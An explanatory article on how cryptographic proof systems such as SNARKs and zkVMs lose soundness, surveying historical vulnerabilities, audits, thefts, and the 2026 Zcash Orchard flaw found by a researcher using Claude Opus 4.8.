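# Frontier AI models as auditors and attackers of cryptographic proof systems

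## What a proof system promises and how soundness fails

A cryptographic proof system lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The statement is usually that a certain program, run on certain inputs, gave a certain output. Checking the proof can take far less work than rerunning the program, and in many systems the verifier learns nothing about the prover's private data. Blockchains use proof systems to compress many transactions into one short proof, and to enforce payment rules while keeping the amounts secret. A proof system is unsound if it accepts false statements, which on a blockchain can allow someone to forge money. Security researchers now use frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) to look for such flaws, and attackers can use the same models.

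The modern idea of a proof system dates from the mid-1980s, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs. A classical proof is a fixed text that a reader checks line by line. In the newer kind, as MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) describe it, a prover and a verifier exchange messages, and the verifier may choose its questions at random, which introduces a small chance of error. Much of the theory is about keeping that chance small whatever the prover does.

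### Statement, witness and circuit

Before anyone can prove a computation, a developer has to write it as a circuit, a set of equations (constraints) over a finite field. A finite field is a number system with a fixed number of elements, and in the simplest ones arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. The prover supplies values for the variables. Some are public, such as the output, and the private ones are called the witness. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security flaws in proof systems, describes the prover's usual task as showing knowledge of a witness w such that f(x, w) = y, for a function f and a public input x. In a private payment, the witness might hold the amount and the sender's secret key, and the constraints would require that the sender owns the coins and that no more goes out than came in.

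Their survey concerns SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), in which the whole proof is one short message that anyone can check at any time. Such a system should have three properties:

- Completeness: an honest prover with a valid witness can always convince the verifier.
- Soundness: a cheating prover cannot get the verifier to accept a false statement, except with negligible probability.
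- Zero-knowledge: the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

A proof system is sound if, for every false statement and every strategy the prover might follow, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε, the soundness error. MIT's notes start with ε = 1/3 and shrink it by running the protocol many times. They also allow the prover unlimited computing power. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a proof system for claims about trained language models, requires soundness only against efficient provers. Cryptographers call a system with this weaker guarantee an argument. Convincing proofs of false statements may exist in such a system, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

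For some statements, a proof that they are true is of little use to the verifier. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, studies Merkle trees, which condense a large table into one short hash value, the root. To show that an entry belongs to the table, a prover supplies a path of hashes from the entry up to the root. Because the hash function maps long inputs to short outputs, a heuristic argument suggests that almost every root has a valid path for almost any entry, including entries that were never in the table. The statement "a valid path exists" is therefore nearly always true, so the verifier needs to know that this prover holds one. This stronger property is called knowledge soundness, though engineers tend to say "soundness" for both.

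### How small the chance of cheating is

The sumcheck protocol, a building block of many proof systems, gives a numerical example of such a guarantee. The prover claims that a polynomial in m variables sums to a certain total over all possible settings of the variables to 0 or 1. With 20 variables, the sum has 2²⁰ terms, about a million, and the protocol is designed to let the verifier check the total without computing them all.

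The protocol removes one variable per round. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which should equal the original polynomial summed over all the other variables. The verifier checks that the values of the prover's polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then draws a random field element and substitutes it for that variable. The value of the prover's polynomial at that element becomes the claim for the next round. After the last round, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial once, at the point formed by the random elements, and compares the result with the final claim.

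A prover who starts from a false total must send a wrong polynomial in some round, because correct ones would add up to the true total. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d elements of the field. A wrong polynomial therefore escapes a random draw with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Over all the rounds, the probability that the verifier accepts a false total is at most

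(degree × number of variables) / field size = d·m/|F|.

MIT's notes use the polynomial x₁ + x₂ over a field of seven elements as an example, and a small variation on it illustrates the bound. The true total is 4, but the prover claims 5. The correct first polynomial is 2x + 1, but the prover sends 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0, so the prover succeeds in this round with probability 1/7. If it fails, it has another 1/7 chance in the next round. Altogether, the prover succeeds with probability 13/49, about 27%, slightly under the bound of 2/7.

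Fields used in practice are much larger. With degree 3 and 20 variables, the bound is 60/|F|, which is about 3 in 100 million for a field of size 2³¹ and about 2 × 10⁻³⁷ for one of size 2¹²⁸. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the bound in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Unlike testing against particular attacks, the proof covers every prover strategy, including, as Kim spells out, those in which each message depends on all earlier random draws.

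A chance of three in 100 million is still too large for practical use. A prover who prepares proofs without a live verifier can keep trying until it gets a lucky draw, and a computer can make tens of millions of attempts quickly. Many provers still calculate in fields of about 31 bits for speed, but Kim explains that they compensate by drawing the random challenges from a larger field built on top of the small one. KoalaBear, one of these small fields, has 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 elements. Its quartic extension has the fourth power of that number, which reduces the chance in the 20-variable example to about 3 × 10⁻³⁶.

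Engineers usually quote security in bits, where n bits means that an attacker should need about 2ⁿ attempts. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, has set a target of 128 bits for proofs that would secure the chain. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) lists milestones of 100 provable bits by May 2026 and 128 by December.

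None of this arithmetic helps if the circuit is wrong. Kim points out that when a check is missing, the protocol proves a weaker statement than its designers intended. The prover can then succeed every time without relying on chance.

### A division with a missing check

Circuits can add and multiply, but they have no operation for whole-number division. To prove that a = 17 divided by b = 5 gives 3 remainder 2, the prover computes the answer outside the circuit and enters the quotient q and remainder r as witness values. The circuit should then check that a = q·b + r and that r < b. If the developer forgets the second check, the circuit accepts the correct pair (3, 2), but it also accepts the wrong pair (2, 7), since 2·5 + 7 = 17. A circuit that accepts false witnesses because it lacks a needed constraint is called under-constrained.

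Restoring the constraint r < b is not enough, because arithmetic in the field wraps around. In a toy field of 101 elements, 64·5 = 320 becomes 17, so the circuit would accept 64 remainder 0 as the result of 17 ÷ 5. The developer also has to bound the quotient so that q·b + r never reaches 101.

| Constraints in the circuit (field of 101 elements) | Pairs (q, r) that pass for 17 ÷ 5 |
|---|---|
| a = q·b + r | 101 pairs, including (3, 2) and (2, 7) |
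| a = q·b + r and r < b | (3, 2), (64, 0), (84, 1), (23, 3), (43, 4) |
| a = q·b + r, r < b and q ≤ 19 | (3, 2) |

Auditors have found this mistake in working code. Zellic's *Unconstrained arithmetic operations*, an audit finding on the Brevis developer kit, describes division functions whose only constraint was a = q·b + r. An averaging function used the quotient and ignored the remainder, so a malicious prover could have reported any average. Zellic recommended bounds on both values, and Brevis fixed the code.

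According to the security firm Cantina, Polygon zkEVM, a system for proving Ethereum transactions, compared the remainder with the dividend instead of the divisor, so it would have accepted 9 remainder 11 for 101 divided by 10. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Block and Delta Layers* describes a smaller error, in which the circuit allowed the remainder to equal the divisor (r ≤ b instead of r < b). This makes no difference for 17 divided by 5, but for 15 divided by 5 the circuit accepted 2 remainder 5 as well as 3 remainder 0.

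### Why honest tests pass

Honest users would never run into these errors. The normal prover software divides correctly and enters 3 remainder 2, which satisfies the circuit with or without r < b. Every witness that satisfies the full circuit also satisfies one with a constraint missing, so a missing constraint can't make an honest run fail. A constraint that shouldn't be there is much easier to notice, because honest users' proofs fail.

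Developers' own tests mostly have the same limitation. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), the security firm OtterSec's account of flaws in six proof systems, notes that unit and integration tests both run the honest prover. Randomly corrupting proofs is little better, because a random change will almost always break some other check. A useful test needs a prover that supplies a false witness and keeps everything else consistent with it.

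A mathematical proof can also have this blind spot. Kim's circuit includes a constraint that ties each hash in a Merkle path to the next one up. Witnesses from the standard encoder satisfy this constraint by construction, so a theorem about those witnesses alone would still be true without it. Kim therefore had to prove the result for any input a prover might send.

### Five layers of failure

Soundness depends on the written security proof, the circuit, the verifier's code, the setup parameters and a mathematical problem that the designers assume is hard. An error in any one of them can break soundness.

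A security proof can contain a mistake. It can also rest on a conjecture that later turns out to be false. The Ethereum Foundation warns that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might then have only 80. Or the proof may cover a slightly different protocol from the one the software implements. Kim's bounds, for instance, cover the interactive protocol, which has a live verifier, but not the non-interactive version.

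Chaliasos and colleagues found that insufficient constraints are the most frequent vulnerability in circuits. Developers forget a range check, compute a value without constraining it, or reuse a component on the assumption that another part of the program checks its inputs. Sometimes the circuit's source code is correct, but the compiler introduces an error when it turns the code into equations.

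The verifier's code can be wrong even when the circuit is right. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) reports such an error in Dusk Network, a blockchain with private transfers. The verifier used four values from the proof without checking them against the trusted data in its verification key, so a malicious prover could have minted coins.

The Fiat–Shamir step is a particularly delicate part of this code. In an interactive protocol, the verifier asks random questions after the prover has committed to its values. On a blockchain no verifier is there to ask them, so the prover derives each question by hashing everything that came before, and the verifier recomputes the hash. Because the hash output is unpredictable, it serves as the random question. But the hash has to cover every value that the later checks use. If one is missing, the prover can learn the question first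 and choose that value afterwards.

OtterSec found omissions of this sort in Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The six teams fixed them between October 2025 and March 2026, each with one or two lines of code. OtterSec partly blames academic papers, which tend to describe the interactive protocol and leave the hashing to the programmer. Modular code also contributes, because each module's author may assume another module has hashed the value.

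Some SNARKs also need a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that derives public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept the secrets could forge proofs, so several participants contribute randomness in turn, and the result is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their secret. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two applications whose developers skipped the last step, which adds randomness specific to the circuit. This left a placeholder value in the verification key that let anyone forge proofs. White-hat hackers drained about $1.4 million from the lottery Foom to keep thieves from taking it. An attacker took the entire balance of Veil, a small privacy pool, which was about $5,000. These were the first known exploits against live systems of this kind, and neither involved a flaw in the circuits' equations.

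Proof systems rely on a problem that designers believe nobody can solve in a feasible time, such as recovering a secret multiplier from a point on an elliptic curve like BN254, or finding two inputs with the same hash. A solution to that problem would break every system that relies on it, even if the code had no bugs. Sometimes an implementation does not meet the usual assumption. The hash function in Kim's system is fast, but its collisions are easy to find, so Kim has to assume instead that nobody can open one position of the tree to two different entries.

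### Virtual machines that prove their work

Writing a new circuit for every application is slow and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) avoids this work by proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. Its circuit describes a processor that fetches and executes instructions one after another. Developers can write in a familiar language and compile to a standard instruction set such as RISC-V. Despite the name, some zkVMs produce short proofs without the zero-knowledge property.

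In a zkVM, a gap in the constraints for one instruction affects every program that uses that instruction. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) defines a soundness bug as an input and a witness that satisfy the constraints even though the witness records a different computation from the one a reference model of the processor performs. The definition assumes an attacker who knows all of the source code. HackenProof's *Proof Forgery* (2025) reports a bug in the RISC Zero zkVM, whose verifier accepted a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0. Cantina describes a missing constraint in the same zkVM. When an instruction read one register twice, the circuit did not force the two readings to agree.

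*Arguzz* (2025) describes a tool that searches for such gaps automatically. The tool changes something in the middle of a program's execution and carries the effects through the remaining steps, so that the false record is internally consistent. If the verifier accepts the resulting proof, a constraint is missing. The Ethereum Foundation notes that on a chain secured by such proofs, an attacker with a forged proof could create tokens or take other people's funds.

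### Shielded pools, hidden attacks and the turnstile

A shielded pool is a part of a cryptocurrency in which amounts and parties are hidden and proofs enforce the rules. Zcash has several. On a public ledger, anyone can check that a payment balances by adding up the coins going in and the coins coming out. Outsiders can't see these amounts in a shielded pool, so they have to rely on the proof to show that the payment balances.

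This makes an attack hard to detect afterwards. A prover who entered (2, 7) in the faulty division circuit would have produced a valid proof of the circuit as written, and zero-knowledge guarantees that the proof does not reveal which pair was used. In a shielded pool, the same guarantee hides a counterfeit payment. The theft from Veil was discovered because its withdrawals were public. Chaliasos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK, but added that attacks on private systems can be especially hard to detect. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that a pool is sound. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby acknowledge in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that cryptography alone cannot determine whether anyone exploited the flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool before it was repaired in June 2026.

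Zcash has a partial safeguard called the turnstile, an accounting rule that stops more coins from leaving a shielded pool than publicly entered it. Transfers inside a pool are secret, but the amounts entering and leaving are visible, so anyone can track the pool's balance. According to Zcash's documentation, every node must reject a block that would make a pool's balance negative.

Suppose that 100 coins have entered a pool and a counterfeiter has created 30 more inside it. The turnstile lets only 100 leave, but it cannot distinguish counterfeit coins from real ones. If the counterfeiter withdraws 30 first, 30 honest coins are stuck. *What is the turnstile in Zcash?*, a help page from ZODL, one of the organisations that develop Zcash, describes the counterfeit coins as stranded in the old pool while the genuine ones move on, but that happens only if the honest holders leave first. The turnstile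 protects the total supply, and so the people who hold coins elsewhere, but it cannot compensate those still in the pool for their losses.

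## How soundness bugs were found before AI auditors

For most of the time proof systems have been in use, people found soundness bugs by reading code. The best record of their work is the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, who collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems from 2018 to 2024. They went through 107 audit reports from security firms hired to review projects' code and kept the critical and high-impact flaws specific to SNARKs. They added 16 flaws from public disclosures and 24 from the bug trackers of popular projects.

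### The 141 vulnerabilities

The survey divides the software into four layers: the circuit, the frontend (the compiler that turns source code into equations), the backend (the code that sets up, produces and checks proofs) and the integration layer (the application that uses the proofs).

| Layer | Bugs | Share of all bugs | Broke soundness | Came from audit reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 70% | 94 | 86 |
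| Backend | 23 | 16% | 17 | 7 |
| Integration | 13 | 9% | 11 | 8 |
| Frontend | 6 | 4% | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 141 | 100% | 124 | 101 |

Of the 141 bugs, 124 (88%) broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and three leaked private data. The imbalance probably arises partly because honest users run into completeness bugs before an audit.

Of the 99 circuit bugs, 95 were cases of insufficient constraints. The most common cause, with 34 bugs, was mistranslating ordinary program logic into equations. In 25 cases, a component left its inputs unconstrained. In another 14, the program computed a value but never constrained it. Nine bugs came from reusing a component in a setting it was not built for, and eight from forgetting that field arithmetic wraps around.

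Of the 23 backend bugs, 16 were in verifiers. Most integration bugs were missing checks on data that the application passed to the proof system. Another kind of integration error can affect services such as Tornado Cash, which pools users' deposits to hide where the money came from. Each deposit has a secret one-time number, and the contract must reject any number it has already accepted. If the contract skips that check, a user can withdraw the same deposit repeatedly, even if the circuit is correct.

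Audit reports supplied 87% of the circuit bugs but only seven of the 23 backend bugs and none of the compiler bugs (last column of the table). Auditors may have examined backends and compilers less often, if projects hired them to review the projects' own circuits and assumed that the compiler and verifier library were correct. But an error in a shared library affects every application built on it.

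Many of the reports in the survey lacked a proof of concept, so some of the bugs may not have been exploitable. Chaliasos and colleagues warn that flaws people already know how to detect are over-represented in public reports.

### Who found the best-known bugs

Zcash launched in October 2016 with a flaw in its setup parameters. According to the vulnerability database entry *CVE-2019-7167* (OSV, 2019), the key-generation procedure produced extra values that let a cheating prover bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another. Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018, the night before a conference talk (The Hacker News, 2019). Fortune (2019) reports that he noticed it while tidying the slides, and that it came from a published paper on which several other currencies also relied.

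Only four people knew of the flaw until a network upgrade removed it on 28 October 2018, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Nobody knows whether anyone counterfeited Zcash before then. The company disclosed the flaw the following February. Other currencies had copied the affected code, and Fortune reported that one of them, Bitcoin Private, with a market value of $18 million, was apparently still vulnerable on the day of the disclosure.

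A mistake in a paper can also spread to independent implementations. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a family of Fiat–Shamir errors under the name Frozen Heart. The affected verifiers left values out of the hash that generates the random questions, which Chaliasos and colleagues attribute to incomplete descriptions in the original papers. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) describes how the firm then searched more code for the same mistake with Paul Grubbs of the University of Michigan and Quang Dao of Carnegie Mellon University, and found it in Incognito Chain, a network for private payments. Incognito Chain's developers released a corrected version, which the network's validators adopted.

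The rule about hashing was already well known when zkSecurity found a violation of it in Solana, a large public blockchain, in June 2025. The flaw was in the program that checks proofs for transfers with encrypted amounts. Some of these proofs show that at least one of two statements is true without revealing which. To do this, the prover supplies part of the random question, which the verifier must include in the hash. Solana's verifier left it out. According to Cantina, a forged proof could have bypassed fee validation and thereby made forbidden changes to encrypted balances. Solana's developers paused confidential transfers immediately and later disabled the whole proof-checking program. zkSecurity knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

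The RISC Zero bug of the same year was a circuit error that allowed two readings of one register to disagree in certain instructions that use three registers. RISC Zero fixed the circuit and took steps to protect verifiers already running on blockchains. Cantina does not name the person who found the bug or say how long it had existed. LambdaClass and its partners combined two separate flaws in SP1, another zkVM, into a working exploit. They also noticed that one stage of the verification code lacked a check that other stages performed.

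*CVE-2025-30147* (Sanso, 2025) describes a bug in Besu, a program for running an Ethereum node. On 15 March 2025, an entrant in an audit contest reported that Besu performed two checks on elliptic-curve points in the wrong order. The report led Antonio Sanso to examine the matching code for BN254, an older curve that many on-chain verifiers use, and he found that one of the checks was missing. A valid point must lie on the curve and belong to the right subgroup of its points. Besu checked only the subgroup, and a point from a different curve could pass that check.

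Sanso reported the problem on 17 March, and the Besu team fixed it that day. Other Ethereum clients did not have the bug, so the main danger was that Besu nodes would accept a block that the rest of the network rejected. Sanso does not say when the error entered the code.

Gabizon's discovery was partly luck. The searches that led to the bugs in Incognito Chain and Besu were more methodical, because the researchers started from one known mistake and looked for others like it.

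### How the automatic tools work

A static analyser reads source code without running it, traces which variables depend on which others, and compares the result with a list of known mistakes. In Circom, a language for writing circuits, one operator only computes a value, while another computes and constrains it. In 2019, a hash function in a widely used Circom library had the first operator where it needed the second, so no equation tied the hash to its input. zkSecurity says an attacker could have used this bug to drain Tornado Cash.

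Tools with predefined rules, such as Circomspect, check for errors of this type. They are fast, but each usually handles one language and a limited range of mistakes. They also raise false alarms, because some values need no constraint of their own and the tool cannot determine what the developer intended.

Solvers can give a firmer answer. A solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To test a circuit, the tool makes two copies of it, gives both the same inputs and asks for different outputs. For the division circuit in the previous section, with inputs 17 and 5, the conditions are:

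- 17 = 5·q₁ + r₁
- 17 = 5·q₂ + r₂
- (q₁, r₁) differs from (q₂, r₂)

If the circuit has no other constraints, the solver can return (3, 2) and (2, 7), which demonstrates the bug. If the circuit includes the bounds on the quotient and remainder, the solver can prove that no second answer exists. In practice the tool treats the inputs as unknowns too, so the result covers every division the circuit might perform.

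However, solvers are slow at finite-field arithmetic and may time out on large circuits. Chaliasos and colleagues name this as a weakness of the solver-based tools Picus and Korrekt. The test also establishes only that the output is unique. A circuit that adds two numbers when it should subtract them still has exactly one output for each input, so it passes. To catch that error, a tool needs a statement of what the circuit should compute. CIVER, for example, checks Circom components against conditions on their inputs and outputs.

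Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and checking for misbehaviour. General-purpose fuzzers such as AFL detect crashes, but a verifier that accepts a false proof does not crash, so the fuzzer needs another way to recognise a wrong result. Comparing the output with that of a reference implementation helps find errors in the honest computation. To find missing constraints, the fuzzer must also simulate a dishonest prover. Arguzz does this for zkVMs by altering a program's execution partway through.

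The same idea works on a single circuit. The fuzzer changes the code that computes the witness and leaves the constraints alone. In the division example, it might change the code so that the quotient is one too small and the remainder makes up the difference. If the new values satisfy the original constraints and the public output has changed, the circuit is under-constrained. Choosing the changes is the hard part, because most of them violate some constraint.

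*zkCraft* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for part of this choice. Its tool first scores a Circom program's equations and keeps a small pool, typically no more than 32, favoring those with many private variables and few constants. The model then suggests templates for changing the witness computation, along with inputs likely to reach unusual cases. An algebraic search looks for a false witness that fits one of the changes. If it succeeds, it produces a short proof that such a witness exists, and a developer can recover the actual values from the proof.

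The model's output doesn't determine whether something counts as a bug, so a poor suggestion wastes time without adding a false finding. Fu and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because models in earlier studies often wrote circuit code that looked right but had the wrong meaning. They report that zkCraft finds missing and excessive constraints in real Circom code, with few false positives and fewer calls to a solver.

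Auditors rarely used specialised tools in the period the survey covers. Of the 75 audit reports that contained SNARK vulnerabilities, only five mention a tool made for SNARKs, and in four of those the tool is Picus. Ten mention general tools such as AFL. Chaliasos and colleagues found no tool for the integration layer.

### Thefts

The first known exploits took place in February 2026, against Veil and Foom, which had both skipped a setup step. According to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof*, a public analysis of the Veil attack had already described the technique by the time white-hat hackers emptied Foom. For eight months, Foom had offered a bounty worth about $500,000 to anyone who could break it. zkSecurity then asked another firm, Dedaub, to scan Ethereum-compatible blockchains for the same mistake. The scan found a few more faulty verifiers, but none held significant money or had recent activity.

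zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* (2026), published on 6 May, could still say that no malicious attack on a live system of this kind had taken a million dollars. That changed on 14 June, when a thief took about $2.15 million from Aztec Connect, a private payment system on Ethereum that its developers had already wound down. BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to the integration layer. The circuit enforced the correct number of transactions in each batch, but the proof did not expose that number to the contract that held the money. The contract read the number from data that the proof did not cover. It could therefore skip deposits that the proof had credited, which left the thief with balances that no real deposit supported.

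Three days later someone took about $2.2 million from an even older Aztec contract, this time through a fault in the circuit. According to Rekt's *Aztec Bridge*, which draws on the incident report by the developer Aztec Labs, the circuit used the root of the ledger's Merkle tree in two places but never required the two values to match. The contract compared one with the real ledger, while the proof of ownership relied on the other. Aztec Labs had deleted the circuit from its code years earlier, but the deployed verifier still accepted proofs made with it, and nobody could change the contract. This was apparently the first theft of more than a million dollars through an under-constrained circuit.

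A much larger theft in September is harder to classify. Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin, hides transaction amounts, so each transaction needs a range proof that none of the new amounts is negative. Without one, a person could spend 10 coins and create outputs of −4,000 and +4,010, which still add up to 10. Narula (2026) explains that checking range proofs takes a lot of computation, so Liquid's software stored the results for reuse. An error in this store let an attacker avoid the check, create about 4,000 unbacked coins and exchange them for real bitcoin worth about $320 million.

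The attackers called themselves white hats and returned 3,400 bitcoin, but they kept the rest while they argued over a reward. The range proofs were mathematically sound. As in the Aztec Connect case, the error was in the software around the proof, and Narula points out that formal verification of the cryptography alone would not have caught it.

None of these accounts establishes how the June and September attackers found the flaws or whether they used AI. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* mentions advances in AI, but only as background to a bad year for thefts. These cases therefore document losses, but counting the flaws as human discoveries would be a guess.

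### How long bugs lasted and what audits missed

For some of these flaws, published dates give at least a rough lifetime.

| Flaw | Layer | Who found it | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash counterfeiting flaw | Setup parameters | An engineer at the company | 16 months until discovery, 24 until repair |
| Aztec Connect | Integration | Unknown attacker | 26 months after the contract opened to all provers |
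| Older Aztec contract | Circuit | Unknown attacker | More than four years |
| Liquid | Integration | Self-described white hats | About a week |

The Liquid error was so recent because an update meant to fix a different bug apparently introduced it (Gizmodo, 2026). The other flaws lasted more than a year, as did the one in Zcash's Orchard pool. Four cases are too few for a meaningful average, and any average would leave out the bugs nobody has found.

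Several of the failures lay outside what auditors normally examine. zkSecurity admitted that the missing setup step could have occurred at a project it had audited, because clients often leave deployment scripts out of the review. The firm said it would now insist on seeing them. An audit also covers the code at only one moment, so it does not protect against a later faulty update like Liquid's. In the older Aztec contract, the verifier still accepted a circuit that a reviewer reading the current code would not have seen.

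Public cases may also make the bugs look simpler than they are. zkSecurity, which sells audits, says the flaws it finds in paid work are deeper than the ones that become public. It also says developers often concentrate on the difficult mathematics and overlook easier mistakes. By May 2026 it was also running an AI scanner that had caught real bugs in production code, but the firm wrote that the million-dollar bugs still came from human audits.

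## Zcash's Orchard pool: a four-year-old flaw found in a day

Twenty-three days after zkSecurity wrote that the million-dollar bugs still came from human audits, the researcher Taylor Hornby, working with Claude Opus 4.8, found a far more dangerous one in Orchard, the newest of Zcash's shielded pools. The flaw could have let someone create counterfeit coins without leaving a trace, and it had been in Orchard's circuit since the pool opened on 31 May 2022. Hornby found it on 29 May 2026, the day after Anthropic released the model.

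Several teams of experts had examined the design and code by then. Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin (2021), who wrote *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* for the security firm NCC Group, began with the specification in March 2021 and moved on to the implementation in June. *Audits and Historical Issues*, a guide for people working on the Orchard code, lists four public audit reports on Orchard and its proof system, Halo 2. Hornby also knew the project, because he had been a security engineer at Electric Coin Company, which commissioned the NCC review. The report lists him among the staff who received it.

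### How Hornby searched

Shielded Labs, a Swiss nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired Hornby in April 2026 to find flaws in the protocol before attackers did. A reply to the announcement, *Shielded Labs Engages Taylor Hornby as Security Consultant*, suggests an initial term of three months. On 4 April, another researcher, Alex "Scalar" Sol, reported several flaws to Shielded Labs. According to *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated*, they included a crash in Orchard and a bug in the accounting of the turnstile, the last safeguard if a circuit fails.

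Wilcox and colleagues write that Hornby used AI tools alongside traditional methods from the start. Once Opus 4.8 was released, he used it for what they call a highly targeted review of the Orchard circuit. Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) remarks that he found a flaw "fast enough to be embarrassing". The search with Opus 4.8 took about a day, but Hornby had already been working on Zcash for at least four weeks.

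Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026), a repost of an article from the news site CryptoPotato, gives Hornby's account of his method. He built a harness called "zcash-full-stack-auditor", which ran several agents, each a copy of the model with tools and a task. He set the model to its maximum effort and had it search the Halo 2 code, including the Orchard circuit, for failures of soundness and zero-knowledge.

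Around 6 p.m. on 29 May, one of the agents flagged a possible way to spend the same Orchard coins twice. Hornby used Claude to help write a proof of concept, first against a similar circuit and then against the real one. This took roughly six hours, and Hornby said the model needed little guidance beyond a few hints. He reported the flaw to ZODL at 11:53 that night.

Hornby later built a complete test in regtest mode, which runs a private Zcash network on one computer under the same validation rules as the real one. The exploit repeatedly doubled the value of a coin until his test wallet held more than 10 million ZEC (Zcash's currency unit), nearly half of the 21 million that can ever exist. Hornby never sent the transactions to a public network. The test showed that no other check in the Zcash software would have caught the false proofs.

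### The missing constraint

Coins in Orchard are notes, private records of an amount and an owner. To spend a note, the owner publishes a nullifier, a number derived from the note and a secret key. The network rejects repeated nullifiers, as Tornado Cash does with its one-time numbers. This rule prevents double-spending only if each note has exactly one valid nullifier, so the circuit must check that the spender used the right key.

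It does this using the owner's address. An Orchard address determines two points on an elliptic curve, and the second is the first multiplied by the owner's viewing key, which is computed from the secret keys. The circuit repeats this multiplication. A spender with the wrong keys should get the wrong point, and the proof should fail.

The multiplication uses double-and-add, a method that also works with ordinary numbers. To multiply 5 by 13, one writes 13 in binary, 1101, and starts with 5 for the first digit. For each further digit, one doubles the running total, then adds 5 if the digit is 1. The totals after each digit are 5, 15, 30 and 65.

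A circuit that verifies this calculation has to check that the number added each time is 5. In the main loop of Orchard's multiplication, a constraint kept the added point the same from one step to the next, but none required it to equal the point from the address. In the example with ordinary numbers, a prover could add 7 each time and the circuit would accept 75 as the product of 5 and 13.

| Binary digit of 13 | Step | Total when adding 5 | Total when adding 7 |
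|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Double and add | 15 | 17 |
| 0 | Double | 30 | 34 |
| 1 | Double and add | 65 | 75 |

The official security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), traces the error to two lines of code, one for each coordinate of the point. They called a function that enters a private value in the circuit without constraining it. Halo 2 has another function that also requires the value to equal an existing one. The engineers repaired the flaw by using that function for the first step of the loop. The old constraint already made the later steps match the first, so the repair constrained the point in all of them. The mistake resembles the one in Circom's hash function in 2019.

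Reviewers may have missed the gap for so long partly because of the old constraint. A reviewer who checked whether the point had a constraint would have found one, and ordinary tests would have passed because they run the honest prover.

The faulty component is in a library that other projects can use. ZODL shared information with the maintainers of other protocols that had adopted Orchard's technology. The OSV advisory recommends that projects check their own code for uses of the same function where a value should equal a known one.

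### What the flaw put at risk

A dishonest user could have spent one note many times, with a different valid-looking nullifier each time. Someone with another person's viewing key, which normally only lets its holder see incoming payments, could also have spent that person's notes. OSV gives the example of a user who keeps the spending keys on a hardware device but whose linked software wallet is compromised. The flaw did not reveal anyone's private data. The advisory scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

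Zcash's organisations described the danger very differently. ZODL's *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, published when the repair was complete, acknowledges a soundness bug that could have permitted double-spending, but emphasises that user funds remained safe and that the turnstile protects the cap of 21 million coins. On 4 June, Wilcox and colleagues wrote for Shielded Labs that an attacker could have created "an unlimited amount of counterfeit ZEC within Orchard" without anyone being able to detect it. Bankless describes how the news changed from a serious bug that had been safely fixed to a counterfeiting bug that may or may not have been exploited.

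The July OSV advisory again emphasises the turnstile, which made unlimited inflation of the overall supply impossible. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply* reports that the Zcash Foundation, another of the project's organisations, also considered the total supply intact.

These positions are mostly compatible, because Shielded Labs was writing about coins inside the pool and the others mainly about the total supply, which is all the turnstile protects. The advisory blurs this distinction by describing the turnstile as a limit on inflation within the pool.

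BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) points out that a counterfeiter could withdraw small amounts over a long period, and that the shortfall would become visible only when the remaining users tried to withdraw more than the pool had left. The Shielded Labs description was therefore more informative for people with coins in Orchard.

### Whether anyone had used it

A double-spend would have been as hard to detect as any other counterfeiting in a shielded pool, because its nullifiers look exactly like honest ones. OSV says analysts could look for suspicious patterns, such as someone duplicating notes and then merging them, but considers this inconclusive because normal activity varies so much. ZODL and the advisory both correctly state that there is no evidence of exploitation, but double-spending would have left none. Theft is a little easier to notice because the rightful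 owner could not spend the note, but a stolen spending key would look much the same.

Wilcox and colleagues nevertheless consider past counterfeiting unlikely. They argue that many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw for years, that Hornby is exceptionally skilled and was deliberately trying to find flaws before attackers did, and that Zcash fixed it within days.

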